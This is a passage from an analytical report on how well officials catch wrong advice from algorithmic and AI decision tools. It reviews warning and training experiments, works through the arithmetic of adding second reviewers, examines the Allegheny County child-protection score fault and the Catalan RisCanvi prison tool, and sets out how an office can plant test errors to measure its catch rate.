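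| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 3% |
| Third experiment: no AI | 4% | 13% |

The researchers conclude from the first experiment that an agency should emphasise a system's error rate rather than its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, by which time people with no figure had started to follow the wrong advice more often.

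People who received no figure followed wrong advice most often, even though they made the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong (22 per cent, when it was really 17).

The same general warning worked well in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third. Both estimates are imprecise, so they conflict less than they seem to. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, suggests that the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points, with a true effect probably between 1 and 16. That is a useful gain for one paragraph of text, but most of the harm from wrong advice remains. In the third experiment, warned participants still made eight times as many mistakes on these images as people without AI.

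The warnings did not clearly make people do worse when the AI was right. But the images were easy, so someone who distrusted the AI could usually find the right answer alone. A permit official who distrusts a correct suggestion in a complicated case may reach the wrong decision.

Warnings might also make people less likely to keep repeating a faulty system's errors after they stop using it. After the 60 images, everyone classified 25 more without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24 per cent of the images on which it had been wrong, compared with 15 per cent for people who had been warned and 6 per cent for people who had never used it. The researchers think the warning reduced this imitation, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. However, testing the warning's effect requires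 comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and the difference between them was not significant.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

A stronger message can backfire. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort 216 images, first alone and on a later day with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others sorted photographs into real and AI-generated. The advice was about 90 per cent accurate at first, but its accuracy fell steadily to 45 per cent in the middle of the session and then recovered.

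All participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. The researchers told one group to use its advice. They told the other group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, adding that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors.

The call for caution hardly changed what people did. Cautioned participants agreed with 76.8 per cent of the advice and the others with 77.8 per cent. The researchers used d′ to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the cautioned group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Correct advice raised it by about 1.4 in the cautioned group and 1.5 in the other, a small but statistically clear difference. The call for caution therefore reduced the benefit of good advice without clearly protecting people from bad advice.

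A warning about a particular suggestion is more likely to help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw traffic lights scored higher, by somewhere between 1.4 and 13.9 points, and the lights may explain why. But a light can only help if the three AI models behind it don't make the same mistakes as the adviser. If all four were trained on decisions made before the graduate exception became law, the light would be green for every wrongful refusal.

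### Short lessons about AI

Lessons are meant to give people reasons for caution, for example by explaining how a system produces its answers and where it tends to fail. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well. The other read only a general introduction. Both groups then did eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, and four of those answers were wrong.

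| | Lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers followed | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Difference (discrimination) | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The lesson made pupils follow fewer correct answers, a statistically significant difference. They also followed fewer wrong answers, but this fall was smaller and not significant. On these figures, the lesson made pupils more suspicious and worse at telling good advice from bad.

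The design probably exaggerates the harm done by the lesson. Pupils first had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's answer. If they said no, they had to choose from four other answers, which did not include ChatGPT's. So a pupil who said no in order to work out the puzzle alone could not give the correct answer if ChatGPT had given it. The lesson may have encouraged pupils to do their own work, which an agency would welcome, but the experiment counted this as a mistake when ChatGPT was right.

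The sample was also too small to rule out a real benefit. The lesson could have reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed by as much as 27 percentage points, or increased it by as much as 13. The researchers excluded from the analysis five people who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. An agency that wants to know what a compulsory course achieves should include such people, because some of its staff will skim the material too.

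Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a short text by Chiang and Yin that warned people the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. It reduced overreliance, perhaps because it told people where to expect errors. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy lesson helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. Koyuturk and colleagues taught people about AI and how to write better prompts. This made the chatbot less likely to copy people's wrong rankings, but did not stop people's mistakes from spreading into its advice.

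Flawed advice can mislead people even after a longer course, as it did the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Practising with known errors

Unlike a general lesson about AI, practice with known errors could gradually teach an official which mistakes a particular permit system tends to make. The official decides a case, then immediately learns whether the system's suggestion was wrong and why.

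Seeing wrong advice without feedback does not seem to be enough to teach people to reject it. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people did no better at the end of the session than at the beginning, with an average d′ of about 2.0 both times. The researchers had expected them to improve after the middle of the session, when they had seen a lot of wrong advice. The researchers describe giving feedback only during practice without the AI, so participants had to work out for themselves which advice had been wrong.

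Practising the task without advice is not enough either. Before receiving any AI advice, Vicente and Matute's participants practised on the same kinds of image, with feedback, and had to classify at least five out of six correctly. In the third experiment, about a third of their answers on the 60–40 images were still wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. Practice sessions should therefore include wrong suggestions as well as difficult cases.

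Even practice with feedback can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. This seems to have happened when Epping and colleagues had people practise on images of cancerous cells. Medical schools are starting to try practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students had a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and did an exercise using a chatbot.

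An agency could test whether practice helps by randomly dividing officials into three groups. The first would practise on cases with correct and wrong suggestions, the second would practise on the same cases without suggestions, and the third would get no practice. The second group is necessary because working through cases also refreshes people's knowledge of the law. A few weeks later, all three groups would decide new cases with suggestions, some of them wrong. Some of the wrong suggestions should have causes that came up in practice, such as the graduate exception, and others should have new causes. If officials catch only the familiar errors, the training is still useful, but the agency will have to repeat it whenever the law or the system changes.

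### Adding a second reviewer

Janssen and colleagues recommend having more than one person check each decision. With business rules, their participants missed at most 28 per cent of wrong suggestions on average.

If two reviewers each independently miss 28 per cent of errors, they will both miss the same error about 8 per cent of the time (0.28 × 0.28). The agency's gain also depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. The next table assumes that each reviewer catches 72 per cent of wrong suggestions and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, independently of the others.

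| Rule for overruling a suggestion | Wrong suggestions overruled | Correct suggestions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 72% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 92% | 19% |
| Both of two reviewers object | 52% | 1% |
| At least two of three object | 81% | 3% |

If either of two reviewers can overrule a suggestion, the office catches the most errors but also rejects almost twice as many correct suggestions as a single reviewer would. If both have to object, it catches fewer errors than one reviewer alone. An agency that adds a second reviewer without deciding what happens when the two disagree could end up with either result.

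According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs a second person to validate the change. This protects correct ratings from careless changes, but it doesn't catch wrong ratings that the official accepts.

### Why two reviewers miss the same errors

The 8 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, because two reviewers often have the same reasons for missing an error. The same persuasive suggestion can mislead both, or neither may have heard of the graduate exception. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision may also assume that a colleague has already checked the file.

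Differences in difficulty between errors are alone enough to raise the share that both reviewers miss. Suppose half the errors are typing mistakes, which each reviewer misses 6 per cent of the time, and half are missing exceptions, which each misses 50 per cent of the time. Each reviewer still misses 28 per cent on average. But both miss 0.4 per cent of the typing mistakes and 25 per cent of the missing exceptions, or about 13 per cent of all errors. In general, the share that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in miss rates between errors.

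In the Dutch experiment, incorrect decisions did not dominate in any single case. If this means that no more than half the participants missed any one error, then, with an average miss rate of 28 per cent, two randomly chosen participants working separately would both have missed at most 14 per cent of the errors (0.5 × 0.28). This rough limit applies only to the kinds of error in that experiment. Adding reviewers would not help catch an exception that nobody in the office knows about.

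A second person can add little when both find the same problem hard, as the Estonian puzzles show. On each of the four puzzles where ChatGPT was wrong, between 47 and 58 per cent of pupils followed its answer. A second pupil would have helped here, since both members of a pair would have followed the wrong answer only about 27 per cent of the time. But on two of the puzzles, hardly any of the pupils who rejected the wrong answer found the right one. Only one of the 36 pupils solved one of these puzzles, and only two solved the other. Two randomly chosen pupils would both have got such a puzzle wrong about 92 per cent of the time. A second reviewer may therefore notice that something is wrong and still not know the correct decision.

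An agency can estimate the benefit of a second reviewer without running a new experiment. If many officials have separately decided the same cases containing planted errors, the agency can count how often both officials in each possible pair missed an error. To find out how much reviewers influence each other, it could randomly give second reviewers either the file alone, the file and the algorithm's suggestion, or the file, the suggestion and the first official's decision.

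### Sending only disagreements to another person

Having two people check every file is expensive. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the official decide first, the AI then give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settle any disagreement. Many of their participants gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, which an official could not do under this procedure. The researchers did not test it, but its likely workload is easy to calculate.

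Suppose officials decide 90 per cent of cases correctly without advice, the system is right in 95 per cent, and the officials' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They disagree in 140 of every 1,000 cases, with the system wrong in 45 and the official wrong in 95. The auditor has to check only these 14 per cent of files. The system's errors are also less rare among them, at about one in three compared with one in 20 of all cases. If the auditor settles more than 68 per cent of the disagreements correctly, the office makes fewer mistakes than the system would alone.

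The procedure misses cases where the official and the system make the same mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, there are only five such cases. But if officials overlook the same exceptions as the system and so make half of its 50 errors themselves, 25 wrong decisions will never reach the auditor. To find these, the agency would have to send the auditor a random sample of the cases in which the official and the system agreed.

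## Wrong advice in working offices

Officials in an experiment decide short, made-up cases, and their decisions affect no one. At work, they often know more about a case than a test file contains, a supervisor may question their decision, and other cases are waiting. The extra knowledge should help them catch errors and the time pressure should make them miss some, but experiments can't show which effect is larger in a particular office. A software fault in an American county gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff handled wrong advice about real families.

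### A faulty risk score at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) puts the number of calls at 15,000 a year, more than the county can investigate. Call screeners choose which ones to investigate, based on what the caller says and the county's records on the family.

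In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows screeners a risk score. One statistical model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The tool turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child on the call. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool flags the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Screeners can still decide against investigating a flagged call, but they need a supervisor's approval. The county added this requirement to strongly encourage investigation of the riskiest calls. Investigating a call with a low score requires no approval.

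In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied wrong scores from the child welfare screening tool. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit information such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some calls had been wrongly flagged and others had wrongly been left unflagged.

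The fault therefore mixed wrong suggestions with correct ones, as an experimenter would, though not at random. The analysis covers 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. It excludes calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation.

### How screeners treated the wrong scores

The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. But screeners now chose more calls with high scores and fewer with low ones.

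| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Deserved the flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Deserved the flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Had the flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Had the flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners turned down a third of all flagged calls, even though this required a supervisor's approval. They caught 43 per cent of the wrong flags.

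That catch rate overstates how well they spotted wrong flags, because they also turned down many correct ones. Calls that deserved the flag had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score the screen showed, so the follow rate on correct flags was probably close to 71 per cent. On wrong flags it was 57 per cent, which gives a discrimination of about 14 percentage points. These figures also imply that around a third of the flags were wrong, which makes the hotline more like a laboratory test than an office where errors are rare.

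Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated underestimated calls at twice the rate of the others. Social workers then visited the families and offered services in more than half of the underestimated calls sent to them, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had chosen well. When the displayed score was too high, screeners investigated noticeably fewer calls only if the score was near the top of the scale.

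De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records, which were correct, and that they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score on the screen might catch fewer errors. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros or discouraged screeners from opening the records. The county's data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

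The supervisor's role is also unclear. The figures describe final decisions, so they may include calls that a screener wanted to turn down but a supervisor insisted on investigating. If so, screeners noticed more wrong flags than the 43 per cent suggests.

### What counts as an error when the true risk is unknown

In this analysis, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the tool would have calculated with correct inputs. The recalculated score is still only a prediction and may be a bad one. Outcomes cannot reliably show whether it was accurate, because an investigation can change the outcome the model predicts, as *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out. If a child comes to no harm after a visit, the risk may have been low or the visit may have helped. The analysis therefore shows whether screeners made up for a software fault, but it does not show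 whether they judged the danger correctly.

The recalculation may also make the screeners' decisions look better than they were, because the researchers ran it later, after some records had changed. For instance, the county might by then have named a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations turned up information that raised the recalculated scores, the tool would be more likely to appear to have underestimated the investigated calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

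After the tool arrived, the investigation rate for calls that deserved a flag rose from 58 to 71 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the tool. Yet calls that deserved a flag but didn't get one were investigated about as often as those that got one, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the flag caused the rise, calls without it should have been investigated less often. Screeners may have learned from working with the tool which records to look at, or later information may have influenced the recalculated scores.

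The study also lacked a proper comparison group of calls screened without advice. The researchers could not reproduce the fault for calls from before August 2016, so they don't know how often screeners would have investigated the wrongly flagged calls without a flag. The wrong flags may have caused many needless investigations or hardly any.

### Later work on child-protection tools

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) compares the Allegheny screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool alone would have treated Black and white families more unequally than the screeners did, and in one version of the analysis it was also slightly less accurate, by 2 per cent. Some results depend on which calls the researchers include. In one version, the share of calls investigated rose by about 10 per cent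 after the tool arrived, and in the other it barely changed.

Algorithmic advice can also improve officials' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, found that access to the risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, although the estimates are imprecise. An agency can't assume that either its staff or its software will be fairer.

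### The Catalan prison tool and its 3.2 per cent

Officials in Catalonia seem far more compliant. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi, on which Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments, to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, break the terms of a leave or become violent in prison. The Spanish magazine Telos cites a newspaper report that staff had contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009. A Catalan official said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that staff agreed with the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases.

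Agudo and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive compliance, because only 18 per cent of prisoners rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), a government-commissioned audit, allows a similar calculation for violent reoffending. About 68 of every 1,000 released prisoners in its data reoffended violently. At the audit's error rates, the full version of RisCanvi would give a high rating to 19 of those 68 and to 93 of those who did not, so only 17 per cent of the prisoners it rated high-risk would reoffend violently.

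But a high rating can be right even if the prisoner doesn't reoffend. If one in six people in a group reoffends, all six may have deserved the same rating. Officials can only catch faults that are visible when they decide, such as a conviction that a colleague entered twice. A count of overrides, like the 3.2 per cent here, does not show how many of these faults they caught or missed.

Officials can also disagree often with the ratings that matter most even when the overall rate of disagreement is low. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes a sample of released prisoners in which 10.5 per cent had a high rating for violent reoffending and 72.8 per cent had a low one. Officials may have little reason to dispute a low rating. If that sample were typical and all the disagreements concerned high ratings, officials would have changed 30 per cent of the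 high ratings.

The algorithm calculates the rating from assessments by psychologists, social workers and other staff, who score each prisoner on up to 43 items, including hostility and impulsivity. A psychologist who considers a man dangerous can record him as hostile, and the rating will then tend to match the psychologist's view. Some of the 96.8 per cent agreement may therefore show staff influencing the algorithm rather than the algorithm influencing staff. Officials can also grant leave to a prisoner with a high rating, so agreement with the rating does not determine what happens to him.

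To judge how well staff check the algorithm's ratings, the Catalan government would need to know how many ratings had visible faults, how many of staff's changes were right, and what staff would have decided without seeing the rating. It could learn the last by having a second team assess a random sample of prisoners without seeing the algorithm's ratings.

The available research does not settle whether officials catch wrong algorithmic advice in their everyday work. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, a recidivism risk tool, with several groups, including professionals who use the real one. Participants predicted reoffending more accurately with its help, so following such a tool's advice can be sensible. However, *El Estado algorítmico*,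 a legal study of RisCanvi and the Spanish police tool VioGén, concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice.

VioGén rates the risk that a woman who has reported her partner will suffer further violence. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), police accept its ratings about 95 per cent of the time. A judicial review covered the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These deaths do not show how often police had evidence against a low rating, because the review left out women with low ratings who stayed safe.

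### What officials say and what they do

An agency could simply ask its staff how they use a tool. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the United States and Britain. Nine described combining the tool's advice with their own judgment, and five said it had no effect on their decisions. Only one deferred to it. (Two people fell into more than one group.)

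The social worker who deferred had first told Snow that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags about whom the worker's own earlier contact had raised no concerns, and the worker said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects she was being cautious rather than trusting the tool, because social workers have good reason to fear missing an abused child. Nobody described dropping a case against their own judgment because of a low score, which would have been clearer evidence of deference.

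The interviews probably understate how much staff defer to the tools. At least one agency had told staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, so they knew that admitting to it would sound unprofessional. Two of the four sites were not yet using their tools in everyday work, so people there could only guess how they would respond.

People may also not notice that a tool has changed their decisions. One practitioner told Snow that a low score would never make them drop a case, but screeners in Allegheny County investigated noticeably fewer low-scoring calls once they had the tool. A screener who decides one call in 20 differently may sincerely report no change, even if the change is clear in the county's records.

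Records of decisions look the same whether an official read the whole file before agreeing with a score or read none of it. An interviewer who asks about a particular decision on the day it was made can find out which happened, especially if the software also logged which documents the official opened.

### Planting errors in an office's own caseload

An office can measure its catch rate directly by mixing test cases into its ordinary work. Airport security does this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds or misses the item, the software shows that the threat was artificial and records the result.

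A permit office needs more safeguards, because its decisions trigger letters, payments and entries in registers. It should build test cases from closed files, with new names and dates, after experts have established the correct decision. It shouldn't attach wrong suggestions to live applications, since a missed error could harm a real person. The computer system should give test cases a mark that officials can't see, and hold back every decision until it has confirmed that the case is real. That way, a breakdown would delay real letters instead of letting false ones go out. The office must also keep test cases out of its statistics and out of the data it uses to train any future model.

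Officials may want to phone the applicant or the employer. The test team can answer those calls itself, or end the test there and record that the official started checking.

Some offices should not mix test cases with live work. A fake call to a child-protection hotline occupies a screener whom a real child may need. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a randomised trial of wrong scores there ethically unfeasible. A county could instead give screeners old calls to assess during paid training time, but they would then know they were being tested.

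Staff should know in advance that test cases will appear, roughly how many there will be and who will see the results. They should not know which cases are tests until they have decided them. Knowing that there will be tests may make staff more careful, which would distort a one-off experiment. This matters less in a permanent programme, because the extra care becomes part of how the office works.

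The test cases should include correct suggestions as well, or officials could score perfectly by rejecting everything that looks like a test.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose an office has 20 officials and gives each of them five planted errors, all in different files. They catch 70 of the 100. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 0.046. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 61 to 79 per cent.

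This calculation assumes the 100 answers are independent, which is reasonable here because the office tested all its staff equally and wants to know only about them. If it tested a few officials and applied the result to the rest, or used the same ten files repeatedly, the true margin would be wider.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many planted errors. With 400, a catch rate of 70 per cent would have an interval from about 65.5 to 74.5 per cent. If the office's 20 officials each decide 25 applications a day for 220 days, they handle 110,000 a year, and only about one case in 275 would contain a planted error. If 1 per cent of the real suggestions are wrong, the planted errors would raise the share of wrong suggestions to only about 1.4 per cent. Errors would therefore be only a little less rare during the test, which matters because their rarity makes them hard to notice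 at work.

One year of results could show whether the office as a whole misses more errors late in the day, or more wrongful grants than wrongful refusals. Each official would have seen only 20 planted errors, which is too few to rank individuals.

### Making planted errors as hard as real ones

Test designers can plant only the errors they think of. They will probably include wrong salaries and missing diplomas, but leave out a legal exception that nobody in the office has heard of. Using errors from successful appeals is more realistic, but it also leaves out errors that nobody has found.

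Another method is to break a copy of the system in a realistic way and use the errors it produces. The office could replace some inputs with zeros, as happened in Allegheny County, or run last year's rules on this year's applications. Some errors would be obvious and others subtle, and nobody would have picked them for being easy to recognise. Experts would still have to confirm the correct decision in each case.

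The office can then compare its catch rate on planted errors with an estimate for real ones. Suppose the system makes 10,000 real suggestions and officials overrule 100 of them. Experts decide all 100 cases afresh and find that officials were right to overrule the system in 40. The experts also decide a random 1,000 of the 9,900 accepted cases and find that the suggestion was wrong in six, which implies that officials missed about 59 errors among the 9,900. Officials caught 40 of about 99 real errors, or roughly 40 per cent.

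Because the estimate rests on only six errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 65 per cent. Even so, if the same officials caught 70 per cent of the planted errors, those errors were probably too easy to spot. The office could use the experts' six cases to decide what kinds of error to plant next.
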